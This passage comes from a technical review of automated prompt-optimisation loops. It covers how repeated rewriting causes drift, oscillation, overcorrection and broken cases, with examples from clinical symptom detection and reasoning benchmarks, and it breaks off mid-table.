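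Pham and colleagues traced much of the worst damage to a group of sensible-looking rules. One required the agent to supply a concrete answer whenever it marked a task as complete, although many AppWorld tasks expect no answer. With such rules in the prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expect none, compared with 37.5% without them. The critic, which received only each task's pass or fail result, marked this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. When it received the result of each individual check, it wrote no such rule. The critic made the mistake, but ACE as they ran it merged only near-duplicate rules, so this one stayed in the prompt.

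They also ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, which allows a rough comparison between adding entries, as ACE does, and rewriting everything. Across the eight combinations that both methods share, the average score is 51.6 with ACE, 61.3 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 53.8 with neither. One AppWorld combination accounts for most of the gap between the two methods, and without it ACE averages 56.3 and Dynamic Cheatsheet 58.2. The largest loss from full rewriting in any run was 14.0 points. The feedback also differed, since Dynamic Cheatsheet didn't receive the scores. These results show that protecting old entries doesn't guarantee a stable loop, but they don't show that full rewriting is better.

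In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed accretion much further, running a 4-billion-parameter model on FiNER for 1,000 steps with an ACE variant that could only add entries to its playbook. The playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on separate validation questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%.

Most of that fall came from answers the scoring program could not use. The share of samples with no recognisable final answer rose from 17.6% at step 150 to 71.8% at step 1,000, and many others contained the wrong number of labels. The model may still have known the right labels but lost track of the instructions in such a long prompt. This was a single run with a small model, and a stronger one might have done better. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports a related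 problem. ACE performed worse on FiNER with MiniMax M2.1 as the critic and rewriter than with DeepSeek-V3.1. Training with MiniMax M2.1 stopped early because the playbook outgrew the model's context window, the most text it can read at once.

### Which edits to allow

A playbook that only grows needs a way to remove bad entries. Nguyen and colleagues compared several by giving the rewriter one extra operation at a time. Merging similar entries raised accuracy from 53.6% to 60.0% on FiNER and from 70.0% to 78.0% on financial calculations. Updating or deleting entries also helped on both tasks. Allowing all the operations together raised accuracy less on average than merging alone. Each result comes from one run.

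Pham and colleagues found that the critic's own records are a poor guide to what should go. Cutting each ACE playbook to 40% of its length, based on the helpful and harmful tags, left the average at 50.9. They then measured the effects directly. Their method sorts the entries into eight blocks of related advice and includes each block in a practice task with probability ½. The effect of block j is

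θ(j) = E[ y | j included ] − E[ y | j left out ]

where y is the score on a practice task. Because the other blocks vary at random too, the same few hundred practice runs can measure all eight. Keeping only the blocks with a positive estimate, within the same length limit, raised the average from 51.2 to 61.9. The tags and the measured effects had a rank correlation of just 0.21, where 1 would mean that they put the blocks in the same order.

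The strongest evidence against editing entries in place comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a study of the notes an agent keeps between tasks. In its clearest case, the agent became worse at the same problems its notes came from. The experiment varied which changes the model could make and whether it could see its old notes while writing new ones.

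| Changes allowed | Old notes visible | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite | Yes | 43.2 |
| Add only | Yes | 50.0 |
| Add and delete | Yes | 64.0 |
| Add only | No | 70.0 |

Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points. Hiding the old notes from an add-only model gained 20.0 points, so the old notes' influence on new ones did about as much harm as rewriting. ACE's incremental updates protect against rewriting but not against this influence, because its rewriter has access to the existing playbook.

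Agents that shorten their own working history when it becomes too long provide further evidence that rewriting is to blame. Although this is not prompt optimisation, it also involves a model rewriting the whole text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which such rewrites kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Copying the constraints out separately and pinning them in place preserved most of them. In a software repair test, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as having a model summarise them, and cost less. The paper concludes that constraints are lost more because of the rewriting than the shortening.

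### Measuring changes in meaning

Length can stay the same while the content changes, so researchers also measure how far a text moves in meaning. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used two measures based on embeddings. If V(t) is the embedding of the text at turn t, then

drift(t) = 1 − V(1)·V(t) / (‖V(1)‖ ‖V(t)‖)

volatility(t) = 1 − V(t−1)·V(t) / (‖V(t−1)‖ ‖V(t)‖)

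Drift measures how far the current prompt's embedding is from the first prompt's, and volatility measures how far it is from the previous prompt's. Each is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Many small changes in the same direction can produce high drift with low volatility. In the GEPA runs by Pandey and colleagues, the prompts' embeddings tended to move in a consistent direction, with a larger jump at around iteration 12 on both tasks. They call their work preliminary and did not establish what caused the jump. Neither measure shows whether a change is good or bad, and changing one word to reverse a rule might barely move the embedding.

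Javaji and colleagues studied repeated rewriting of answers rather than prompts. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, coding and mathematics, and asked for 11 revisions of every answer. Some requests were vague ("improve it"), and others named a goal, such as more novelty or faster code. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous answer and the request, without the original task.

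| Domain | Change in meaning | Growth in length | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The largest; final drift of 0.38 to 0.73 when asked for novelty | Up to 16 times with the same request | Requests for novelty raised originality early and lowered feasibility later |
| Code | Little after the second turn | More than 40 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 34 times for GPT-OSS-20B with vague requests | The best models peaked at turn 1, at up to 90% correct, and often fell to near zero by turn 4 |
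| Mathematics | The smallest; volatility mostly below 0.05 | Up to 38 times when asked to elaborate | Claude rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, Llama 3.1 8B from 6.9% to 40.5% |

The missing task probably explains much of the coding result. A model that tries to improve a program without the specification can easily produce one that fails the original tests. Prompt loops can have the same weakness, because a rewriter that never sees the original prompt can lose track of the prompt's purpose, as happened with ProTeGi's jailbreak prompt.

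The mathematics result was the opposite, and it is harder to explain. When asked to elaborate on each step, Llama 3.1 8B reached 82% on problems chosen for their difficulty. A Gemini model graded the answers against reference solutions, and such a large gain for a small model should be checked another way.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated rewriting of plain text, with no feedback and no task to improve at. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one example using Thai, the original report was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car. In the final version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock.

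Similar languages did less damage, and French did the least. When each round passed through four languages and two models, the share of statements in the new text that the original supported fell to about 5% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. This measure would not penalise a rewrite that only left things out, as in context collapse, because it covers only statements that appear in the new text. Rephrasing within English also caused losses, despite an instruction to preserve the full meaning.

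Mohamed and colleagues slowed the damage in two ways that a prompt loop could also adopt. They lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Near zero, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at 1.0 it kept getting worse. They also gave the model a stricter instruction not to add, omit or modify any detail. A prompt rewriter cannot follow that instruction completely, because it has to change something, but it could leave unchanged every part of the prompt that the critique does not mention.

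## How overcorrection makes a loop oscillate

A rewriter that edits only the part of the prompt mentioned in the critique can still change that part too much. Suppose a model is prompted to flag medical notes that record chest pain, and it misses some. A critic that receives only the missed notes will recommend a looser rule, such as flagging any discomfort in the chest. The looser rule catches the missed notes but also flags patients with heartburn. If the next critic receives only these false alarms, it will recommend a stricter rule, and the model may start to miss real cases again. Both critiques are sensible given the errors behind them, but neither critic can determine how far the rule can move before the opposite error appears, because that requires cases the model currently gets right, and the critics received only errors.

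Two measures keep the two kinds of error apart:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

TP is the number of notes with chest pain that the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of notes without chest pain that the model leaves alone, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. A looser rule usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and a stricter rule does the reverse.

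### How hard a loop can correct

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when the swings die out. Let x(t) be the distance between the prompt's strictness at cycle t and the best threshold. A positive x means that the prompt is too strict, and a negative x means that it is too loose. Each rewrite moves the prompt back by g times the distance, so

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t) = (1 − g)x(t)

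| Strength of correction, g | x over five versions, starting at 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | Approaches the target from one side |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 | Overshoots every time, but settles |
| 2.2 | 8, −9.6, 11.5, −13.8, 16.6 | Swings further every time |

The distance from the target shrinks each cycle when g is between 0 and 2, and it changes sign each cycle when g is above 1. Corrections of strength 0.5 and 1.5 approach the target equally fast, but at 1.5 the error alternates in direction. At 2.2, each correction leaves a bigger error than the one before. A real classifier can't become stricter or looser without limit, so it would end up jumping between flagging nothing and flagging everything.

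Errors in measurement make strong corrections riskier. Suppose the critic misjudges the distance by a random amount with variance s² at each cycle. The prompt then never settles exactly, and for g between 0 and 2 the variance of x approaches

Var(x) = g·s² / (2 − g)

This is a third of s² when g is 0.5 and three times s² when g is 1.5. A loop with only a handful of positive cases has a large s², so it can keep swinging even when g is below 2. A text rewriter can't set g, because its edits have no fixed step size.

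### Swings in a system that reads clinical notes

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) documented such swings in Pythia, an open-source system that rewrites prompts for yes-or-no questions about medical notes. Pythia divides the loop among five agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. The Specialist is the task model. The Sensitivity Improver writes a critique of each missed case, and the Sensitivity Summarizer turns those critiques into a new prompt with more patterns to look for. The Specificity Improver and Specificity Summarizer do the same for false alarms, but add exclusion rules.

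After each cycle, Pythia compares sensitivity and specificity with target levels and works on whichever falls short, or on sensitivity if both do. Each rewrite therefore responds to only one kind of error. The loop stops when both measures reach their targets or after seven iterations. It also has a rule for undoing bad edits, based on the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out the true negatives, so a model gets no credit for correctly labeling the many easy notes that do not mention the symptom. If a new prompt lowers F1, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt and shows the Summarizer the failed version as an example to avoid.

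The experiment used 400 notes, one per patient, which clinicians had labelled for shortness of breath, chest pain and brain fog after Covid-19. Pythia developed its prompts on 200 of them, and the other 200 were held out as what Cagan and colleagues call the validation set. Each starting prompt was only the symptom's name. The table gives F1 on the held-out notes.

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1, first iteration | F1, seventh iteration | Relative change |
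|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | −45% |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | −17% |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | −64% |

Brain fog had the widest swings. Sensitivity on the held-out notes ranged from 1.0 to 0.0 and reached zero at the third and sixth iterations. Accuracy at those two points was still 95% to 97%, because a model that flags nobody is right about every patient without the symptom. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the classifier was detecting no cases.

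Cagan and colleagues describe a repeating pattern in which pushing for specificity cuts sensitivity, trying to recover sensitivity destabilizes the prompt further, and the swings grow. This fits Pythia's design, but the brain-fog results are weak evidence that the swings grew, because sensitivity had already reached zero at the third iteration and could go no lower at the sixth. The collapses also came three iterations apart, whereas the simple model changes direction at every cycle. Pythia can work on the same kind of error twice in a row or return to an earlier prompt, so its swings need not be regular.

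The held-out set of 200 notes contained only six cases of brain fog. This number can be worked out from the baseline that Cagan and colleagues used, which flagged any note containing a term from an expert-chosen list. The brain-fog list flagged all 200 notes and had an F1 of 0.058. If k notes are positive, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2k / (200 + k), so k must be six. One case therefore changes sensitivity by about 17 percentage points, and it can also change F1 substantially. A prompt that finds two of the six cases and raises eight false alarms has an F1 of 0.25, and finding one more case would raise it to 0.35.

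The swings are still real changes in the classifier, because the held-out notes were the same at every iteration. A sensitivity of 1.0 at one iteration and 0.0 at another means the classifier changed its answer on all six positive notes. But six notes are too few to show how much sensitivity would have changed across a larger group of patients.

The evidence that rarer symptoms cause worse instability is also mixed. Only brain fog, the rarest, collapsed to zero sensitivity. But the F1 scores do not fit Cagan and colleagues' claim that severity was inversely proportional to prevalence. Shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45% of its F1, while chest pain lost 17%. Shortness of breath also had the largest absolute drop of the three, at 0.34. The symptoms also differ in more than prevalence. Doctors have settled terms for chest pain but describe brain fog in many ways, which could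 make its prompts unstable at any prevalence. Three symptoms are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Steering the loop or choosing afterwards

Cagan and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the damage. The first was a guiding agent that checked the results after each iteration. If they had not improved on the previous iteration, the agent paused the loop and instructed it to change direction. The second was retrospective selection, in which a selector agent waited until all seven iterations had finished and then picked the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes. The next table compares the two. All scores are for held-out notes except those in the second column.

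| Symptom | Guiding agent, development F1 | Guiding agent | Selector | Last unguided prompt | Best unguided prompt in hindsight | Expert word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.058 |
| Chest pain | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

With the guiding agent, the swings on the development notes became smaller, but the best brain-fog prompt found none of the six held-out cases. Cagan and colleagues conclude that steering increased overfitting, meaning that the prompt fit details of the development notes that don't carry over to other notes. The evidence for this comes from brain fog. For shortness of breath, the guided prompt did better on the held-out notes than on the development notes and matched the selector's prompt. The tables give development scores only for the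 guided runs, so readers can't compare overfitting with and without the agent. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a web summary of the same work, reports instead that the agent pushed the system to flag more notes and made the swings worse.

The selector prevented the collapse, but it chose the first iteration for all three symptoms. Those prompts had been through one rewrite at most, so a user who stopped the loop after one iteration would have got the same prompts with much less computation. The results show that a loop should keep its old versions, because the last one may be much worse than an earlier one, but not that the selector can pick out a useful improvement from a later cycle. It missed the one later prompt that was much better, the second brain-fog prompt with an F1 of 0.44, although singling out that prompt after seeing the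 held-out scores makes it look better than it is.

As Cagan and colleagues describe it, Pythia's ordinary procedure already ends by choosing the prompt with the best development F1. They say the selector has an advantage because it chooses among prompts written without knowledge of the selection criterion, which leaves less room for overfitting. But Pythia's prompts aren't written entirely without that knowledge, because its rule for undoing bad edits also uses development F1.

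That rule didn't stop the swings, perhaps because it compares each prompt only with the one just before it. Suppose three successive prompts have development scores of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50. Pythia would reject the second and write the third from the first. It would then keep the third because it scored higher than the second, even though it scored lower than the first. Comparing each new prompt with the best one so far would prevent this.

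Ding, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, provide a better, though unintended, comparison of undoing bad edits with choosing the best prompt afterwards. They ran TextGrad on six benchmarks, five times each, with GPT-4o-mini as the task model and GPT-4o as critic and rewriter. One version of the loop always returned to the best prompt so far, while the other always continued from the latest prompt, however bad. Both ended by choosing the prompt with the best score on a selection set, so the second version amounts to retrospective selection.

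The loop that returned to its best prompt averaged 72.4% test accuracy, and the loop that never went back averaged 73.0%. Neither was clearly better, since each did better on three of the six benchmarks and the difference in averages comes from one of them, a question-sorting task. The loop that never went back was unstable, though. On algebra problems, with five examples per cycle, its accuracy on the selection set was more than 20% higher at cycle 56 than at cycle 24. Using ten examples per cycle made the accuracy curve somewhat smoother, but larger batches lowered test accuracy.

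### Cycles with no errors to correct

Repeated rewriting can also produce regular cycles without any feedback. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase ordinary texts, not prompts under optimisation, and then to paraphrase each result, for 15 rounds. Such a process could settle at a fixed point, where the text no longer changes, enter a cycle, where a few versions keep returning, or keep producing new wordings indefinitely.

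Most of the models they tested fell into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection". Wang and colleagues measured the effect with

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2)) for rounds 3 to 15

where T(i) is the text after round i and d is the share of characters that differ, from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a τ of 1. Scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, a single paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.32. A text that had stopped changing would also have a τ of 1, but a comparison of every round with every other showed the odd and even rounds forming two separate groups.

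The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four instructions, alternated among four models or raised the temperature. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping around 5% of the words lowered it to 0.62. Polishing a text, clarifying it, and translating it back and forth led to similar cycles. Wang and colleagues suggest that cycles arise when a task is reversible, because the earlier text is then also a good answer to the request.

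Tightening a rule can undo loosening it, much as one paraphrase can reverse another, so a prompt loop might also return to old wordings. This is a guess, and the two loops differ in that a paraphrasing loop must change the wording every time, while a prompt loop can keep a good version. Wang and colleagues also tried showing the model the previous text along with the current one and asking for something different from both. This lengthened the cycle to three steps but didn't end it.

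### Damping the swings with memory

Numerical optimisers often reduce swings with momentum, which carries part of the last move into the next one. In the simple model of strictness, this adds a term:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t) + β[x(t) − x(t−1)]

The model then settles whenever g is between 0 and 2(1 + β), provided that β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, even g = 2.2, which diverged before, now settles: 8, −9.6, 2.7, 2.9, −3.4, 0.9. Momentum can also make a loop with small corrections overshoot. With g = 0.5, which approached the target smoothly before, the values become 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1. Momentum damps oscillation because moves in opposite directions partly cancel, but moves in the same direction build up and can carry the prompt past its target.

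Textual versions of momentum, such as TextGrad's list of earlier prompts, have no β, so the weight given to the past depends on the model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *REVOLVE* that textual momentum can make instability worse, because the rewriter responds to repeated feedback with larger changes and overshoots. Their method has a model compare the task model's responses under the current and previous prompts, and uses the comparison to encourage gradual change. They liken this to measuring the curvature of a numerical loss, though the method doesn't calculate curvature.

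On two reasoning tasks with four models each, REVOLVE's prompts scored 90.9% on average, compared with 88.6% for TextGrad and 88.8% for TextGrad with momentum. REVOLVE beat plain TextGrad in five of the eight comparisons and tied in two. All these loops accepted a new prompt only when it scored higher on a selection set than the current one, so the results are weak evidence about swings from one prompt to the next.

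The evidence for steadier progress is uneven, and it comes from revising answers rather than prompts. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to machine-learning questions with REVOLVE, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 46.4% over three rounds. A majority vote across the rounds produced the final figure of 57.1%. With TextGrad with momentum, accuracy fell further, to 44.4%, and the vote reached only 47.4%. REVOLVE did better here, but its improvement came from combining the rounds, since the revisions themselves made the answers worse.

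Other designs store the feedback instead of the text. *DLPO* (2025) shows the model the feedback from the last three cycles and tells it that the later feedback is more relevant. *SkillGrad* (2026), which rewrites the instruction files that agents use, keeps a list of diagnoses and records whether each is new, recurring, unresolved or already dealt with. Such a record could help with overcorrection, since a critic may be less likely to repeat a complaint when the record shows that the prompt already covers it.

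A more direct remedy is to tell the rewriter what its last edit did. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, built a loop in which GPT-5 receives a list of the examples its previous edit fixed and broke. The loop continues from each new prompt, even if it did worse than the last one. In one run on a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay, the first edit broke seven of the 25 selection examples and fixed one, lowering accuracy from 68% to 44%. The second edit fixed seven and broke none, raising accuracy to 72%. Accuracy later reached 80%. On the test questions, the final prompt got one fewer right than the starting prompt.

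Mitra and Mahmud then ran the later rounds on the same task five times with the list and five times without it. With the list, an average of 3.1 of the 25 examples used for feedback changed between right and wrong each round, compared with 5.2 without it. The list came with extra instructions, including one to leave alone any wording that the evidence did not implicate, so the list itself may not explain the whole difference. Test accuracy still fell by about as much with the list (5.3 points) as without it (5.7 points).

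Ding and colleagues choose the starting point for each rewrite from a memory of every past prompt and the running average of its scores. At each cycle, their method draws five prompts at random, favouring those with higher averages, and tests them on a fresh batch of examples. In one version, the rewriter then works from the prompt that scores best. In another, it writes the new prompt in blocks, drawing on a random one of the five for each block. A bad rewrite is therefore unlikely to become the next starting point, and the loop is not tied to a single high-scoring prompt.

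The two versions averaged 74.1% and 74.6% on the six benchmarks when added to TextGrad, compared with 73.0% for continuing from the latest prompt. Both versions also test five prompts in every cycle, so some of the gain may come from the extra testing. Giving the rewriter a longer list of past prompts was less reliable. Increasing the list from five prompts to 12 could lower accuracy with TextGrad's own form of momentum.

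## How fixing some cases breaks others

Mitra and Mahmud told their rewriter which examples its last edit had broken, but only after the edit was already in the prompt. Such breakage is hard to avoid because the task model reads the whole prompt before every case, so a rule added for one message becomes part of the instructions for all the others. The rewriter can attach a condition to the rule ("if the message mentions a parcel"), but a language model may not apply a condition as exactly as a computer program would.

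Rules written for hard cases are a common cause of errors on easy ones. Suppose a model miscounts the vegetables in a long list of mixed objects. The rewriter adds an instruction to list every object, sort the objects into categories and count only the right category. This may fix the count for the long list, but the model now follows the same procedure when asked only how many apples there are, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

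### When a fix costs more than it gains

Whether an edit pays off depends on how good the prompt already is. Let a be the prompt's accuracy, b the share of its wrong answers that the edit corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the edit spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·b − a·r

An edit to the prompt raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of right answers it breaks, where a is the accuracy before the edit. This ratio rises with accuracy because a more accurate prompt has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break. It is 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 3.5 at 78% and 9 at 90%.

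Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *StraGo*, counted how many answers several prompt optimisers corrected and how many they spoiled. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 started at 78% accuracy. ProTeGi's final prompt corrected 90 wrong answers, more than a third of the total, but spoiled 95 right ones, so accuracy fell slightly. StraGo's critic examines successes as well as failures. Its prompt corrected fewer answers, 70, but spoiled only 41, a net gain of 29 on about 1,170 questions. Both results probably overstate the methods' performance, because Wu and colleagues tried five final prompts from each method on the test questions and reported the best.

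A total score can hide the cases a prompt change breaks if the change also fixes others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested hand-written prompt changes on three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about form. The table shows how many cases Qwen 2.5, a small open model, got fully right.

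| Prompt | Extraction | Cited answers | Instructions | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Original plus generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Original plus a full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Original plus guidance meant to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

Adding generic rules gained 18 extraction cases but lost 17 cited answers, and the total barely changed. The full system prompt lost ten cited answers but raised the total by 15, so a loop that compared only totals would accept it. Even the guidance Commey wrote to avoid conflicts with the tasks lost five cited answers. The effects also depended on the model. With Llama 3, the generic rules raised cited answers from 19 to 22.

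The extraction gains are partly due to a weak starting prompt, which often led the models to wrap the data in explanations that the format didn't allow. The check on cited answers looked only for citation marks and expected words, so it didn't test whether the sources supported the answer. Each case ran only once, but a fall from 26 to 9 out of 30 is too large to dismiss as chance.

In the optimiser logs that Gong and Wen studied, redundant material was associated with losses on sequential tasks but a 3.2-point gain on commonsense tasks. The gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

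### Answers that change with the wording

An edit can also break cases that have nothing to do with its content, because a rewriter usually rewords more of the prompt than it needs to. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, measured how much wording alone matters. They had a model paraphrase a prompt K times without changing its meaning and calculated a flip rate for each case i:

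flip rate(i) = (1/K) · Σ 1[ŷ(i,k) ≠ ŷ(i,0)]

Here ŷ(i,0) is the answer under the original prompt, ŷ(i,k) is the answer under the k-th paraphrase, and the bracket equals 1 when the two differ. A prompt's flip rate is the average over all cases. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used three paraphrases.

Accuracy was a poor guide to this kind of stability. When they tried many prompts for one task with Llama 3 70B, prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. They then ran a prompt-rewriting loop on three tasks involving medical records, with three models, and compared two goals. One version of the loop maximised accuracy alone. The other gave accuracy and stability equal weight:

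J(P) = 0.5 · accuracy(P) − 0.5 · flip rate(P)

The joint goal lowered flip rates in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, but it also lowered accuracy in seven. The largest change was for Llama 4 Maverick on a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a patient's chart supports an instruction. Its flip rate was 31% after optimising for accuracy alone, so a rewriter that corrected one fault in that prompt might change nearly a third of the answers just by rewording the rest. The joint goal reduced the flip rate to 4%, but also reduced accuracy from 63% to 53%.

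That is a poor trade-off, and the lower flip rate may not reflect real stability. A prompt that always produced the same answer would have a flip rate of zero, and 53% accuracy is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on a task that involves judging whether clinicians would accept a given response. Its flip rate fell from 9% to 2%, while its accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. The loop used only 50 examples per task, so 3 points of accuracy is one or two cases.

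### Feedback from failures and from successes

*STEVE* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) attributes much of the instability of textual-gradient loops to which cases the critic receives. In its main example, a prompt starts at 74.1% accuracy. A rewrite based on a question the model got wrong raises accuracy to 88.9%, while a rewrite based on a question it got right lowers accuracy to 38.5%. But when the loop keeps refining the prompt on hard cases without checking the others, the prompt grows to more than 1,000 tokens after 12 steps and accuracy falls to 73.2%, just below where it started.

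A published prompt from another such run suggests how this happens. The task is StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The first prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its answer on the last line. After 12 steps of the loop, the prompt tells the model to begin with the answer, which defeats the purpose of reasoning first. It also tells the model to define what counts as a "project", with categories such as TV shows, specials and spin-offs. That rule presumably came from one question about somebody's career, but the prompt now includes it for every question. Other instructions are impossible to follow, such as one to check the conclusion against a known correct answer.

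The STEVE method builds on TextGrad, but shows the critic only failures and tests every new prompt on cases that the first prompt handled correctly. Each of these parts was removed in turn in tests on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as critic and rewriter and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model.

| Version | Grade-school mathematics | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
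| Feedback from successes only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Feedback from failures, no test on preserved cases | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Full STEVE | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that feedback from successes is noisy and often destructive, but their table supports a milder claim. Feedback from successes changed accuracy by less than 2 points on each benchmark, far less than the 36-point drop in their example. The table may understate the damage, since STEVE finally chooses the best version on a validation set and can return the starting prompt. They also tested a version that learns from both successes and failures, but its three scores are identical to TextGrad's in their main results, so it seems to be plain TextGrad. Because TextGrad also lacks the test on preserved cases, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding successes.

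The claim is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Melcer and colleagues that training on false answers did little harm. Under a false answer key, the critic often receives a correct answer marked as wrong. If criticising correct answers were as destructive as the 38.5% example suggests, those loops should also have done badly. One possible explanation is that the critic responds to the apparent error with harmless general advice. When an answer is marked correct, the critic has no error to explain, but STEVE's prompt still requires it to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent", so it may invent a fault. Nobody has tested this directly. There is reasonable evidence so far that correct answers make poor material for criticism, but only one example and some single-round tests suggest that criticising them ruins prompts.

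Successes may be more useful if the critic uses them to identify what the prompt should keep. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes a loop in which one model reads the failures and recommends changes, while another, used only after a few warm-up cycles, reads the successes and lists the parts of the prompt to keep or strengthen. The second model is meant to stop the rewriter from deleting a useful instruction and having to rediscover it later. StraGo's result on MedQA is some evidence for learning from both kinds of case, although Zhou and Cheng gained less from a random mix of successes and failures than from failures alone.

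### Testing an edit on cases that already work

Before the first cycle, STEVE sets aside the training examples that the starting prompt gets right. This is its preservation set. In each cycle, the critic reads four failures, the rewriter produces three candidate prompts, and the loop tests each candidate on those four failures and on 20 examples drawn at random from the preservation set. A candidate can replace the current prompt only if

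I > λ(t) · R, with λ(t) = 1.5 + 0.1t

If several candidates pass, the loop takes the one with the largest I − λ(t)·R, where I is the improvement on the hard cases, R is the loss on the preserved cases, and t is the cycle number, starting from 0. The weight λ(t) grows during the run, so losses on the preserved cases count more in later cycles.

At t = 0, the loop would accept an edit with an improvement of 0.40 and a loss of 0.15, because the improvement must exceed only 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225. At t = 12, it would reject the same edit, because the threshold rises to 2.7 × 0.15 = 0.405. The published runs end one cycle earlier, at t = 11, when the threshold is 0.39 and the edit still passes. Those runs also couldn't produce an improvement of 0.40, because they use only four hard cases and improvement therefore moves in steps of 0.25.

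The next table applies the rule to the group sizes in the published runs.

| Hard cases fixed (of 4) | Most preserved cases the edit may lose (of 20), first cycle | Most it may lose, last cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 |

This rule is lenient because it compares shares of two groups without allowing for their sizes. In the first cycle, an edit that fixes four hard cases can lose 13 of the 20 preserved ones and still pass. If the samples are representative, an edit breaks even when I/R equals a/(1 − a), where a is the prompt's accuracy, so λ should be 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 2.6 at 72%. For the prompt with 74.1% accuracy in Xu and colleagues' example, an edit with an improvement of 0.40 and a loss of 0.15 would correct 10.4% of all cases and spoil 11.1%, and the rule would accept this small net loss. Raising λ as the prompt improves makes sense,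 because a more accurate prompt has more correct cases to lose, but a loop could calculate λ from its current accuracy instead of following a fixed schedule.

The preservation set also comes entirely from cases the starting prompt got right, so if the third rewrite solves a new kind of case, the set doesn't stop the fourth from breaking it. A check on 20 cases is also noisy. Commey recommends a set that doesn't depend on the starting prompt, with 50 to 200 examples that people choose to cover each main use and each known failure. Developers store the set alongside the prompt and run it after every change, as they do with regression tests. Choosing the examples by hand takes more work than drawing them automatically, and the set protects only the cases its makers thought to include.

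The main comparison covered STEVE and competing methods on ten reasoning benchmarks with three critics, or 30 settings in all. STEVE scored highest in 26 and tied in one. It beat REVOLVE, the next best method, by 3.4 points on average. Its clearest advantage was that it never finished below its starting prompt, which happened to TextGrad in five settings and REVOLVE in one.

These averages need some caution because the test sets had only 23 to 100 questions, and scores were unstable even before the critic played any part. On a set of 30 questions about a table of penguins, the same kind of starting prompt with the same task model scored 80.8%, 66.2% and 63.5% in the three sets of runs. A difference of 3 or 4 points in one setting therefore means little, though winning 26 of 30 is harder to explain by chance.

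A second comparison used newer models, with GPT-5.4 as critic and rewriter and GPT-5.4 mini as the task model.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
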